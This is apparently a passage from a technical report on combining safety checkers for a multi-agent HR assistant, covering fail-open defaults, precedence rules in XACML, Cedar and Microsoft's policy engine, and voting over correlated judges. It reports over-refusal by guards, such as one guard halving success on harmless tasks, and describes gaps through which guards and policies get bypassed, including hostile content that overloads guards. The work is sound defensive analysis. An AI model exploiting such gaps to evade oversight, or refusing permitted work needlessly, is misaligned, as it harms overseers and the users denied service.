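*PACE* (2026) gives a formula for this dilution. If *K* agents communicate over *T* rounds with a total budget of *B* tokens, each call has

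(*B* − tokens for instructions and message history) / (*K* × *T*)

left for reasoning. The HR assistant's budget is 50,000 tokens per task. If three agents used 4,000 tokens each on instructions and history over four rounds, each call would have (50,000 − 12,000) / 12, or about 3,200 tokens. A single agent with the same overhead would have 46,000.

Coordination can also make results worse. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, each given half of the information needed to solve a problem, with one agent that had all of it. The comparison covered 11 models and 32 tasks that a single agent could usually solve. The weakest models' scores fell by about half when they had to cooperate, and even the strongest models' scores fell somewhat. In failed attempts, agents often invented facts, didn't ask for information they lacked, didn't combine the two halves,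 or accepted an answer without working it out again. Instructions aimed at these four faults recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests that the main problem was communication rather than reasoning ability.

These results don't directly measure the cost of safety checks. A checking agent that returns one verdict to an orchestrator doesn't converse with it, so independent agents are the closest comparison. But the results are a good reason not to split one judgement between two checkers. If one checker received Dana's request and another received the draft email, they would have to exchange messages to discover that the attachment was wrong, whereas one checker with both documents could compare them directly.

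Making more model calls doesn't always lengthen the wait proportionally. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) found that several agents made 1.70 times as many model calls as a single agent and cost 2.02 times as much, but took only 1.31 times as long because some agents ran in parallel. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a system of small agents took 7.9 seconds, while a single agent using the same model took 21.8. The single agent processed its whole history at every turn, while the small agents received short prompts. Both studies measured task work rather than safety checks, but the same reasoning favours giving each checker a short input.

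### How false refusals add up

Five checks with 1% false refusals each reach a combined 4.9% only if their errors are independent. In practice they rarely are, but the combined rate always has limits:

largest single rate ≤ combined rate ≤ sum of all the rates

The combined rate ranges from 1%, if all five checks block the same requests, to 5%, if no two ever block the same request. The HR assistant would therefore wrongly refuse between 995 and 4,975 people a day. Selecting fewer checks helps, but running them in parallel instead of in sequence does not, since any one of them can block the request either way.

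A longer task gives a safety check more chances to make an error. Kachuee and colleagues tuned each of MAS-Guard's experts to flag at most 1% of harmless cases, but an expert may judge many events in one task. With ten judgements per task and a 1% false-flag rate for each, between 1% and 10% of harmless tasks would get at least one false flag, or 9.6% if the errors were independent.

To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, the company would have to keep each of the five checks at or below 0.2%. By the rule of thumb for error-free tests, showing this for one check takes about 1,500 harmless requests with no false flags. It is easier to measure the combined rate by running all five checks on the same harmless requests, without stopping at the first block, and counting the requests that at least one check would refuse.

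### When a check gives no verdict

The orchestrator needs a deadline for each check and a default for when no verdict arrives. The default can be to let the request continue (failing open) or to stop it (failing closed).

MAS-Guard fails open when its optional deadline passes, and records the timeout. The application's owner can configure how it handles some other faults, such as whether to isolate an agent that has no charter, but can't configure how it handles timeouts in the current version.

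There is a reasonable argument for this design. Suppose the HR company's screener gives no verdict on 500 of the 100,000 daily requests. If these are a random sample, two or three of them break policy. Failing open would produce those two or three misses, while failing closed would refuse about 497 legitimate requests. HR considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false refusal, so failing open would do about a tenth as much harm. The payroll access rule runs separately, so it would still apply.

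The argument depends on the timeouts being random. At HR's valuation, failing closed is better once more than 1 in 21 of the requests without a verdict, or about 24 of the 500, break policy. Zhou and colleagues found that hostile content can overload guards, so the requests most likely to cause a timeout may also be the most dangerous. In that case, an average day's traffic is a poor guide to how many of the requests without a verdict break policy.

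For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Its Guardrails library does the opposite by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check can't run, the library reports that the check found nothing and continues. A stricter setting raises an error instead. The documentation calls the default "fail-safe" mode, which could mislead a developer who expects the safe option to stop the request. Its example of a fault is an invalid model name, which, unlike a timeout, would disable the check for every request until somebody noticed.

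The HR company doesn't need one default for everything. It can often offer a reduced service instead:

| Missing verdict | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- |
| Access | Denies the query |
| Traffic | Applies a small fixed limit |
| Redaction | Leaves the text out |
| Screening | Answers without payroll or email |
| Policy | Tries once more, then refuses |
| Leak | Holds the answer or email |
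| Source support | Shows the policy passages instead of an answer |

The orchestrator should also keep any verdict that arrived before the deadline. If the recipient rule has already blocked an email, a timeout in another check must not release it.

A check can also return a verdict on incomplete evidence without any sign of failure. If the input to one of MAS-Guard's experts is too long, the system first removes older messages and then cuts long passages in the middle. The limits are 100,000 tokens for user messages and 200,000 for the other experts, so this would rarely affect the HR assistant. But an expert that returns "allow" after such a cut hasn't examined everything the acting model may read. The orchestrator should treat that verdict as missing for the part that was cut.

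### Outdated rules and verdicts

A check can work perfectly and still apply an outdated rule. Suppose HR closes the pay review at 14:00 and forbids further emails to the review team. An agent that read the rules at 13:58 proposes sending one at 14:01. If the check relies on the agent's copy of the rules, it will allow the email.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose storing rules outside the agents' conversations. Each rule has its original wording, a test that code can run, a scope, a priority, an expiry date and a version number. The system computes a short fingerprint of all current rules and permissions, and an agent has to submit the fingerprint it worked from with every important action. If the fingerprint is out of date, the system blocks the action. Otherwise it checks that:

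1. the agent's delegated rights are still valid and cover the action
2. the data may pass through this channel
3. the action passes every rule's test
4. the agent has supplied any evidence the rules require.

The action runs only if it passes all of these, and the system logs the decision and the reason. In the HR example, the agent would have to fetch the new rules, which would stop the email.

Verdicts can become outdated too. If the content check approves a draft while the acting model is still revising it, the approval applies to text that no longer exists. The orchestrator can detect this by attaching a fingerprint of the draft to each verdict and checking that it matches the email just before sending.

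### Constraints that get lost between agents

Li and colleagues use the term "constraint drift" for a broader problem, in which a safety rule stated at the start of a task gradually stops controlling what the agents do. Suppose Dana writes, "Email Lee my leave balance, but don't mention my sick leave." The first agent summarises this as "Send Lee Dana's leave details." The email agent follows the summary and includes her sick leave. Neither agent has obviously malfunctioned, and no attacker was involved.

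They describe five forms of drift, using coding agents as examples. In the HR assistant, these might be:

| Form of drift | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Memory | A summary leaves out "don't mention my sick leave" |
| Authority | Permission to read one record becomes permission to search the team's records |
| Information flow | The payroll agent puts the sick leave in a message to the email agent |
| Accountability | The log shows that an email left, but not which request authorised it |
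| Pressure to succeed | An agent skips the confirmation step because tasks then finish more often |

Li and colleagues tested their approach by replaying 4,979 recorded runs from the AgentLeak benchmark. Filtering only the final outputs left leaks somewhere in 68.8% of runs. Checking messages and shared memory as well reduced this to 5.7%. A further test compared methods of redaction. Removing all sensitive data eliminated forbidden disclosures but also removed everything the recipients were allowed to see. A policy that distinguished between fields kept all the permitted data and left forbidden disclosures in 1.7% of runs.

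This is good evidence for checking internal messages, but it doesn't test most of the theory. The replay covered only data flow and logging, not outdated rules or delegated rights. It also couldn't show how agents would react to missing data, for example by requesting it again. The proposed guarantees hold only if every important action passes through the check and the code correctly identifies what each action does. Toyoda and colleagues' list of paths that most controls miss shows how hard the first condition is to meet.

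Li and colleagues accept that many instructions can't become exact rules, and that checking everything this heavily would make a system unusably slow. They recommend reserving the strictest checks for steps such as disclosure, deletion and delegation. The HR company can do this without building the whole system that Li and colleagues describe. When one agent passes work to another, the application should attach the employee's original message, the permitted recipient and the permitted fields as separate data that no agent can edit. The email agent may still work from a summary, but the check before sending should use the attached data. In Dana's case, sick leave would not be a permitted field, so code could stop the email without interpreting either version of her request.

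## Settling conflicts by fixed rules of precedence

The orchestrator has to turn the verdicts on an event into one decision. The simplest way is a precedence rule, which fixes in advance which verdict wins when several apply. It works without another model call or a person, but it can't settle every kind of conflict.

### Five kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Case in the HR assistant |
| --- | --- |
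| Opposite verdicts on one event | Lee asks the assistant to email Omar's salary to the pay-review team. The recipient rule allows the email, but the check on email content blocks it. |
| Contradictory policies | HR lets managers email pay figures to the pay-review team. The privacy officer forbids salaries in any email. |
| Incompatible changes | The redactor replaces the name of the leave contact with "[PERSON]". The source-support check needs that name to compare the answer with the leave policy. |
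| Incompatible duties | The security team wants a record of every payroll query for a year. The privacy officer wants a leaver's data deleted after 30 days. |
| Loops | The content check keeps sending a draft back for correction. Each new draft sets off another payroll query, until the traffic check stops the task. |

When checkers give opposite verdicts, often one has made a mistake, and a better checker would remove the conflict. But contradictory policies conflict even if every checker works perfectly, because their owners want different things. OASIS, a standards organisation, designed its access-control language XACML with such conflicts in mind, noting that a large company's IT, HR, legal and finance departments may each manage part of the security policy. A precedence rule can settle both kinds of conflict, although policy owners should still be told when their policies contradict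 each other.

In the other three cases, giving one agent precedence doesn't help. If the redactor takes precedence, the assistant may send an employee to the wrong contact, and if the source-support check does, the name stays in the text. The company has to change the order in which the two run.

The application can meet both duties only if the log doesn't have to contain names. It could record each query under a random number, keep the link between numbers and employees in a separate table, and delete an employee's row 30 days after they leave. If the security team needs names for the whole year, no software rule can satisfy both owners, and they have to agree on how long to keep the names.

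In the loop, the content check correctly rejects each draft, and the traffic check correctly stops the task at its limit of 15 tool calls. But Lee then sees a message about too many requests, which doesn't explain what was wrong with the draft. The application should reuse the result of the first payroll query, stop after three drafts, and report why the content check rejected them.

### Six rules applied to one email

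Suppose three policies apply to Lee's email. The configuration file lists them in this order:

| Policy | Owner | Verdict | Priority | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sender must confirm any email about pay | Security team | Confirm | 50 | The HR assistant |
| No email may contain a salary | Privacy officer | Block | 100 | The whole company |
| Managers may email their team's pay to the pay-review team | HR | Allow | 10 | One kind of email from the HR assistant |

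The six common precedence rules give three different results. The last column shows what would happen if the privacy officer dropped the ban.

| Precedence rule | Which verdict wins | Lee's email | Without the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most restrictive wins | The strictest on a fixed scale | Block | Confirm |
| Deny overrides | Any block; if there is none, any allow | Block | Allow |
| Permit overrides | Any allow; if there is none, any block | Allow | Allow |
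| First match | That of the first policy in the list that applies | Confirm | Confirm |
| Highest priority | That of the policy with the largest priority number | Block | Confirm |
| Most specific | That of the policy with the narrowest scope | Allow | Allow |

"Most restrictive wins" and "deny overrides" give different results only when no agent blocks the email. Deny overrides has only two verdicts, permit and deny, so a request for confirmation is lost. A developer can keep the request by attaching it to the permit verdict as an obligation, XACML's term for an action that must accompany a decision.

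A precedence rule also determines whose decision is final. Under deny overrides, any of the three owners can stop the email. Under highest priority, HR could release it by raising its priority from 10 to 101, and the privacy officer could respond with 102. Under most specific, the owner with the narrowest policy wins, which encourages everyone to write exceptions.

The permit-overrides rule is dangerous for most checking agents. When the injection screener returns "allow", it has only found no injection. Permit overrides would treat that as permission and release an email even if the recipient rule had blocked it. Permit overrides suits policies that grant rights, such as HR's, but not checks that look for faults.

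### How XACML and Cedar combine policies

An XACML policy can return "NotApplicable" as well as "Permit" or "Deny", so a policy that doesn't concern an event needn't approve it. If an error prevents a verdict, the policy returns "Indeterminate". OASIS defines combining algorithms, which are precedence rules for these four results, including deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable. Users may also write their own.

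Only-one-applicable returns "Indeterminate" whenever more than one policy applies. That would be a nuisance in daily use, but the HR company could run it on test requests to find policies that overlap. Deny-unless-permit denies a request only if no policy permits it, so a single permit overrides any number of denials, and it would allow Lee's email. A developer who wants denials to win and always needs a definite answer has to choose permit-unless-deny, even though its name sounds less strict. It permits everything no policy denies, including requests that no policy covers.

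Cedar has one fixed procedure:

1. If the request satisfies any "forbid" policy, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if it satisfies any "permit" policy, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

When "forbid" policies override permits, people can understand a "forbid" policy without reading the others, because no permit written now or later can weaken it. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives the example of a photo-sharing service where Jane mistakenly lets her friends view an album that contains a private receipt. The service forbids access to other people's private photos, so her friends still can't see the receipt. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same procedure for agents' tool calls.

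Cedar can deny a request in step 1 or step 3. Cedar's documentation calls a denial in step 3 implicit, since it occurs only because nobody has permitted the request, so HR can lift it by adding a permit. A denial in step 1 is explicit, and no permit can lift it. The company should therefore rely on the implicit denial where it can and reserve "forbid" for requests that no department should be able to allow.

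Cedar and XACML treat errors differently. If the policy that bans opening records under a legal hold can't be evaluated because a field is missing, Cedar skips it, but XACML's deny-overrides returns "Indeterminate" because the policy might have denied the request. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error, but an application with 100 working policies might then stop because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar reports which policies failed, so the HR company's code can refuse a payroll query whenever any policy fails. It should, because a short interruption to payroll queries is less harmful than opening a protected record.

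### Microsoft's strategies and defaults

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), the draft specification for the policy engine in its governance toolkit, requires four strategies for resolving conflicts between rules: deny overrides, allow overrides, highest priority and most specific. The draft describes deny overrides as the safest, but the default is highest priority, to stay compatible with earlier versions. If no rule matches, the engine allows the action by default, whereas Cedar would deny it. If the evaluation crashes, the engine denies the action.

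The most-specific strategy has four levels of scope, from global through tenant and organisation to a single agent. HR's policy and the security team's both apply to a single agent, so they would tie, and the security team's policy would win because it has the higher priority number. The level names can be misleading. In the specification, "tenant" covers a team and ranks below "organization", while Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* leaves out the organisation level but describes layers running from organisation to team to agent. A company with rules at both levels should test which one wins.

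The tutorial's sample production policy, "strict", shows how first match can go wrong. The policy denies anything that no rule matches, but its lowest-priority rule logs every tool call for review, and this engine treats logging as a verdict that permits the call. That rule matches every call that names a tool, so these calls never reach the default denial. As a result, the policy blocks code execution, command-line access and calls that break its numerical limits, but allows every other tool. The HR company should keep logging separate from verdicts and list the permitted tools.

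The specification also tries to prevent teams from overriding company-wide bans. In its example, the company forbids deletions with a rule called "no-delete", a team writes a higher-priority rule of the same name that allows them, and the engine discards the team's version. But read literally, the draft protects the ban only against rules with the same name. If the team called its rule "allow-cleanup", the engine would add it to the list, sort by priority and apply the team's rule first. A team's file can also declare that it inherits nothing, which removes all the company's rules above it.

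Combining two rule systems causes a similar problem. The engine can consult Cedar only if none of its own rules matches. If the HR company kept its payroll bans in Cedar and wrote a general rule in Microsoft's format that allowed payroll queries, the engine would never consult the bans. The draft is also unclear about errors. One passage requires the engine to deny an action if it can't communicate with an outside system such as Cedar. Another requires it to skip any system that reports an error and, if every system reports one, to apply the default, which may be "allow".

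Microsoft recommends deny overrides for most companies, and the HR company should follow that advice and set the default to "deny". It also has to test the result, because the component that applies the four strategies is separate from the evaluator that stops at the first matching rule, and choosing a strategy may not change how that evaluator behaves.

### MAS-Guard's ordering

MAS-Guard uses "most restrictive wins" with four possible decisions. Besides allowing, confirming and blocking, it can "reflect", which gives the agent feedback without blocking the event. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the decisions that follow from the individual checks, the combined decision is

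decision = max({allow} ∪ {*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ}), where block > confirm > reflect > allow

Suppose the injection expert finds nothing wrong with Lee's email, the action expert flags that Lee may not have asked for it, and a role check finds a forbidden disclosure. Their decisions are allow, confirm and block respectively, so the maximum is block.

Each local expert returns only "allow" or "block", and the configuration translates "block" into one of the four decisions. A "block" from either of the two injection experts stays a block, and one from the expert on actions becomes a request for confirmation. Kachuee and colleagues settle disagreements by a fixed ordering rather than a majority vote or a further model, because this makes the combination deterministic and avoids another layer of decisions by a model.

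The formula includes "allow" even when no check runs, so an event that no check covers goes through. The current version has no local expert for agents' answers, so the local decision on every answer is "allow", and only the system-wide checks can stop an answer. A company that wants Cedar's behaviour would have to replace "allow" in the formula with "block" for any event that no check examined.

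### Predictable decisions

The strongest reason to let the most restrictive verdict win is that people can predict and check the result. The orchestrator always makes the same decision given the same verdicts, and anyone can work out the reason from the log. A prompted checker's verdicts may still vary.

The order of the verdicts doesn't matter either, because their maximum is the same whatever their order. The checks can therefore run in parallel and finish in any order. AWS reports that the same property has been proved for Cedar using automated reasoning.

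Obligations can depend on the order in which policies run. Suppose two XACML policies deny Lee's email, and one also requires an alert to the privacy officer. Deny-overrides may stop at the first denial, so whether the officer gets the alert can depend on which policy ran first. OASIS warns that the resulting set of obligations is not deterministic and offers fixed-order versions of the algorithm. MAS-Guard waits for all its experts and keeps every result, which avoids the problem unless its deadline passes.

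Microsoft's engine records the winning verdict, the strategy and steps that led to it, and whether the candidates included both "allow" and "deny". The HR company could count these conflicts for each pair of policies. If HR's permission and the privacy officer's ban conflict 40 times a day, the owners of the two policies need to talk, even though the software settles each case.

When MAS-Guard reports the reason for a decision, it includes only the reasons from the checks that returned the strictest verdict, though its log contains more. If Lee's draft has a forbidden attachment and also omits a required note, the agent may learn only about the attachment, correct it, and then fail again because of the note. Since the agent is limited to three drafts, the orchestrator should pass on all the faults at once.

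### The cost of a veto

Under this rule, any checker can block a request on its own, so a single poor one can make the whole application work badly. If one checker wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate requests, the HR assistant wrongly rejects at least 9,950 requests a day, however good the other checkers are.

In the MAS-Guard tests, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the acting model, the guard AgentDoG reduced success on harmless tasks from 50.0% to 25.5%. In one task, it blocked a search for the name of the Zodiac killer, and the agent returned no answer. Kachuee and colleagues tested AgentDoG by itself. If a company added it to a set of good checks and let the strictest verdict win, the set would probably do no better on harmless tasks than AgentDoG alone, because no other check could overrule it. MAS-Guard has the same weakness on a smaller scale. When its role check blocked a harmless document request,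 the full system blocked the request too.

This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to giving every checker an unlimited veto. A company can restrict the vetoes and keep the simple rule.

A fixed rule can limit each checker's veto to the events it judges well. Suppose the HR assistant sends 10,000 legitimate emails a day, 1,000 of which follow a payroll query and contain pay data, and the content check wrongly flags 5% of the emails it reads. If the check can block any email, it stops 500 legitimate ones. If it can block only those that follow a payroll query, it stops 50. The drawback is that it no longer stops violations in other emails, so this limit makes sense only if those emails can do little harm. In one of their benchmarks, Kachuee and colleagues limited vetoes by the direction of the message. A message that broke a role or topic rule led to feedback if it was going to an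 agent and was blocked if it came from one.

Rewriting a policy is often better than overruling it. The privacy officer's ban probably wasn't meant to stop the pay review, so the officer could change it to "No email may contain a salary, except to the pay-review team." The ban would then no longer apply to Lee's email, which would need only his confirmation.

Some vetoes can be replaced with requests for confirmation. In MAS-Guard, the owner can do this by changing the configuration, without retraining a model. If the senders of the 50 wrongly flagged emails confirm 45 of them, only five stay blocked. Confirmation works only for doubts about what the sender intended, and the system must support a verdict that requests it. By default, Microsoft's component for intercepting tool calls denies any call for which the policy requires human approval, so the application has to obtain that approval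 elsewhere.

Other vetoes need exceptions, which should have an end date so that they don't outlive their purpose. In Cedar, the exception has to be part of the ban. NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* gives an example that forbids everything except to accounts with a "break-glass" attribute, a term for emergency access. That attribute has no time limit. The HR company could give each manager in the pay review an end date, written as a number such as 20261130:

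```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"EmailSalary", resource)
unless { principal has reviewUntil &&
         principal.reviewUntil >= context.today };
```

The two ampersands mean "and". The ban needs the test `has reviewUntil` because most employees have no end date. Without the test, the missing field would cause an error, and Cedar would skip the ban for these employees, who are the people it should stop.

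### Why the order of changes matters

Under precedence rules, checks can run in any order because a verdict doesn't change the event. AWS gives a similar reason why order doesn't matter in Cedar, where policies can't change the data that other policies read. A redactor does change what other checks read, so making the same changes in a different order can give different results.

Suppose the assistant drafts "Omar earns 61,000." One redactor replaces names with "[PERSON]". Another replaces a number with "[SALARY]" only if it appears next to an employee's name, to avoid masking dates and room numbers.

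| Order | After the first change | After both changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salaries, then names | Omar earns [SALARY]. | [PERSON] earns [SALARY]. |
| Names, then salaries | [PERSON] earns 61,000. | [PERSON] earns 61,000. |

In the second order, the name is removed first, so the salary redactor no longer finds a name beside the salary and leaves it in. Anyone who knows that the conversation was about Omar can work out whose salary it is. Ranking the verdicts would not have helped, because neither redactor returned a wrong verdict.

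The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of changes, from two orders for two changes to 24 for four, and testing one order gives little information about the others. Microsoft's specification lets a check return rewritten arguments for a tool call, but its rule for chaining several checks covers only decisions to allow or deny, so developers have to decide for themselves how to combine two rewrites.

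The safest method is to find all the text to mask before replacing any of it. Both redactors read the original sentence and return the positions of the text to mask, and code then makes all the replacements at once. The result is "[PERSON] earns [SALARY]" whichever redactor finishes first. If two replacements overlap, the code can apply a precedence rule, such as keeping the one that masks more text.

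The source-support check should run on the answer before redaction, when it can still compare the leave contact's name with the policy. This is acceptable if later changes only mask text, because masking a name can't introduce an unsupported claim. Checks for forbidden content should run on the final version, since that is what the employee will see.

If one check adds the leave contact's name to every answer about leave and the redactor removes it, they will undo each other's changes forever if the application repeats both until nothing changes. The application should stop after two rounds, hold the answer and report the pair of checks to their owners. HR and the privacy officer can then agree that the contact's name, which the leave policy already publishes, doesn't need masking.

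## Settling conflicts by votes, weights and scores

Votes, weights and scores treat each checker's verdict as evidence, which counts for more if other checkers agree or if that checker is usually right. A precedence rule picks the winning verdict without regard to how reliable each checker is. Treating verdicts as evidence can prevent many false refusals, but only if the checkers judge the same question and tend to make different mistakes.

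### When a vote makes sense

Suppose the assistant drafts an email containing Omar's salary and addresses it to a supplier. The traffic limit, the injection screener, the abuse classifier and the source-support check all find nothing wrong, while the recipient rule blocks the email. A majority vote would release it, four to one. None of the four checks that allowed the email looks at the recipient, so their votes are irrelevant to the fault. Adding specialists makes the problem worse, because each new one votes "allow" on everything outside its field.

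The classifiers that Nasrabadi built for a bank's chatbot would have the same problem. They cover five risks: harmful content, off-topic requests, attacks on the system, complaints and vulnerable customers. A customer who describes financial abuse by a relative should set off the classifier for vulnerable customers and perhaps none of the others, so a majority vote would not flag her message.

A vote makes sense when several checkers answer the same question from the same evidence. For example, the HR company could give an employee's request and the drafted email to three prompted models, ask each whether the email contains only what the employee asked to send, and block the email if at least two answer no. The recipient rule would not be part of the vote and could still block the email whatever the result.

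*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of jury to grade chatbots for MLCommons, an industry association. Several evaluator models judge whether a response violates a written standard, because a single evaluator might favour its own developer's products. The method for combining their verdicts prioritises missing few violations and producing repeatable results, but it raises many false alarms. These are tolerable in a benchmark, because they also affect the reference systems that chatbots are compared with, but not at the HR company, where each one stops somebody's email.

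*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a way to make fine-tuned models safer, illustrates the risk of relying on one judge. For some of the models tested, mostly small ones, changing the judge erased or reversed the measured improvement, even though the responses stayed the same. The paper therefore uses the majority vote of three judges, which makes its results less dependent on any one judge but doesn't prove that the majority is right.

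### Three checkers combined in three ways

Suppose each of the three models catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate cases, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two of them object is

- for a violation: 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%
- for a legitimate case: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

If the models judged all 100,000 of the HR assistant's daily requests, the possible rules would give these results:

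| Rule | Violations caught | Legitimate requests refused | Misses a day | False refusals a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One checker alone | 90% | 5% | 50 | 4,975 |
| Any one of three can block | 99.9% | 14.3% | 0 or 1 | about 14,200 |
| A majority must object | 97.2% | 0.7% | 14 | about 720 |
| All three must object | 72.9% | 0.01% | about 136 | about 12 |

Only the majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker. HR has decided that a miss counts as 20 false refusals. At that weight, the majority rule's errors are equivalent to about 1,000 false refusals a day, compared with 2,700 if all three checkers must object, 6,000 for a single checker and 14,200 if any one checker can block. Letting any one checker block would be the better choice only if a miss were about 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal.

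If one model doesn't return a verdict in time, the company needs a rule for combining the other two verdicts. Blocking a request only when both models flag it would catch just 81% of violations, while blocking it when either one does would refuse 9.75% of legitimate requests.

Three checkers can also return three different verdicts if "confirm" is an option. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), a study of product search, settles three-way splits by averaging the models' probabilities for each answer and choosing the answer with the highest average. *Safety Direction Adapter* breaks ties in favour of the largest model. The HR company's orchestrator can use a simpler rule and take the median of the three verdicts, because they fall on a scale from "allow" through "confirm" to "block". The median is the majority's verdict whenever two checkers agree, and "confirm" when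 all three differ.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The table assumes independent errors, but a badly worded request that confuses one language model may well confuse the others. Suppose two checkers have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the misses are independent. The probability that both checkers miss the same violation is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

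For two checkers that each miss 10%, the chance that both miss is 1% when ρ = 0 and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% when ρ = 0.5. If either checker can block a request, the HR assistant's misses rise from 5 a day at ρ = 0 to about 28 at ρ = 0.5. One checker alone would miss 50 a day, so the second prevents about 22 misses, compared with 45 if their errors were independent.

The same formula applies to false refusals. When either checker can block a request, overlapping errors mean fewer false refusals in total. Two checkers that each wrongly flag 5% of requests will together wrongly refuse 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only 7.4% if the correlation is 0.5.

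The effect on a vote depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose, for example, that the three checkers always give the same verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. The correlation between any two checkers' verdicts is then 0.5.

| Rule | Violations caught: independent → correlated | Legitimate requests refused: independent → correlated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one can block | 99.9% → 95% | 14.3% → 9.6% |
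| A majority must object | 97.2% → 93.6% | 0.7% → 2.9% |
| All three must object | 72.9% → 81.5% | 0.01% → 2.5% |

The majority rule is still better than a single checker on both counts, but its false refusals rise fourfold, to about 2,850 a day.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what the HR company's source-support check has to decide. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges *k* and their average correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

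effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges are worth 1.7, and adding more judges can never raise the total above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Using models from different developers helped little, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

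Kohli used many examples on which people also disagree, so the models would probably do better on clear-cut leave questions. A company needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel is a reasonable choice because it at least beats its average member.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often favoured a shared error.

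Voting can still protect against manipulation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models acting as judges resist prompt injections better than single models do. If an injection fools one of three models, the result is still correct as long as the other two give the right verdict. According to the study, models with overlapping training data share biases, so they can't be fully independent. The HR company should therefore choose its three models by comparing their errors on its own emails, since different brand names are a poor guide to independence.

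### Seven safeguards tested together

Overlap matters when any check can block, too. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a set of seven safeguards:

- two filters for unusual text
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two probes on the acting model's hidden states
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- a component that answers several altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of the answers

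They used 100 harmful requests and attacked the acting model without protection, with each safeguard alone, and with the safeguards combined, repeating each test three times. They measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. The main results for the acting model Vicuna-7B were:

| Protection | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
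| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six did not measurably change attack success and more than tripled false refusals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether particular pairs of safeguards fail together. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes any two safeguards look related even if they work differently. To allow for this, they repeated the same attack on the unprotected model. Successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was distinguishable from the repeated runs, because the highest correlation was only 0.026 above the runs' average, and the correlations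 between runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

A correlation near 0.6 is still far from independence, but the experiment can't attribute the safeguards' shared failures to similarities in how they work. The difficulty of the requests accounted for about 71% of the association. Developers also can't use these correlations in the formula for joint misses, because the formula requires both checkers to judge the same input, and each safeguard faced attacks tailored to it.

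When all the safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts, four of them blocked 0, 0, 7 and 30. The two that blocked nothing had a correlation of 1 with each other because neither changed the model's answers. A developer should therefore compare the results of each check with the results without any check before comparing checks with one another.

Adding up separate measurements can underestimate how often combined safeguards refuse harmless prompts. For 60% of the harmless prompts, at least one safeguard refused when tested alone, so a developer might expect the full set to refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model responds, so together they can cause refusals that none causes alone. The separate tests also underestimated how many attacks would succeed against the six safeguards without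 the guard model, giving an estimate of 47% when the actual rate was 57%.

Both acting models in the study, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, are small and date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Llama-2 refused half of the harmless prompts even without safeguards, and all of them with the full set. The guard model let through 3% of one type of attack but 19% of another. The study didn't cover prompt injection or longer conversations. But the gap between separate and combined measurements has a plausible cause that could also affect newer systems. The HR company can look for this gap by running all its checks together on its own traffic.

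### Weighting the votes

Equal votes suit equally good checkers. If their error rates differ, the orchestrator can weight each verdict by how much it changes the odds of a violation. For example, if a checker flags 90% of violations and 5% of safe content, its "block" multiplies the odds by 90/5 = 18, and its "allow" multiplies them by 10/95, or about 0.105.

The HR company starts with odds of 1 to 199. If two such checkers block a request and the third allows it, the odds become 18 × 18 × 0.105 / 199, or a probability of about 15%, which is above HR's blocking threshold of 4.8%. If one blocks it and two allow it, the probability is only 0.1%. For three equally good, independent checkers, the weighted calculation therefore gives the same decisions as a majority vote.

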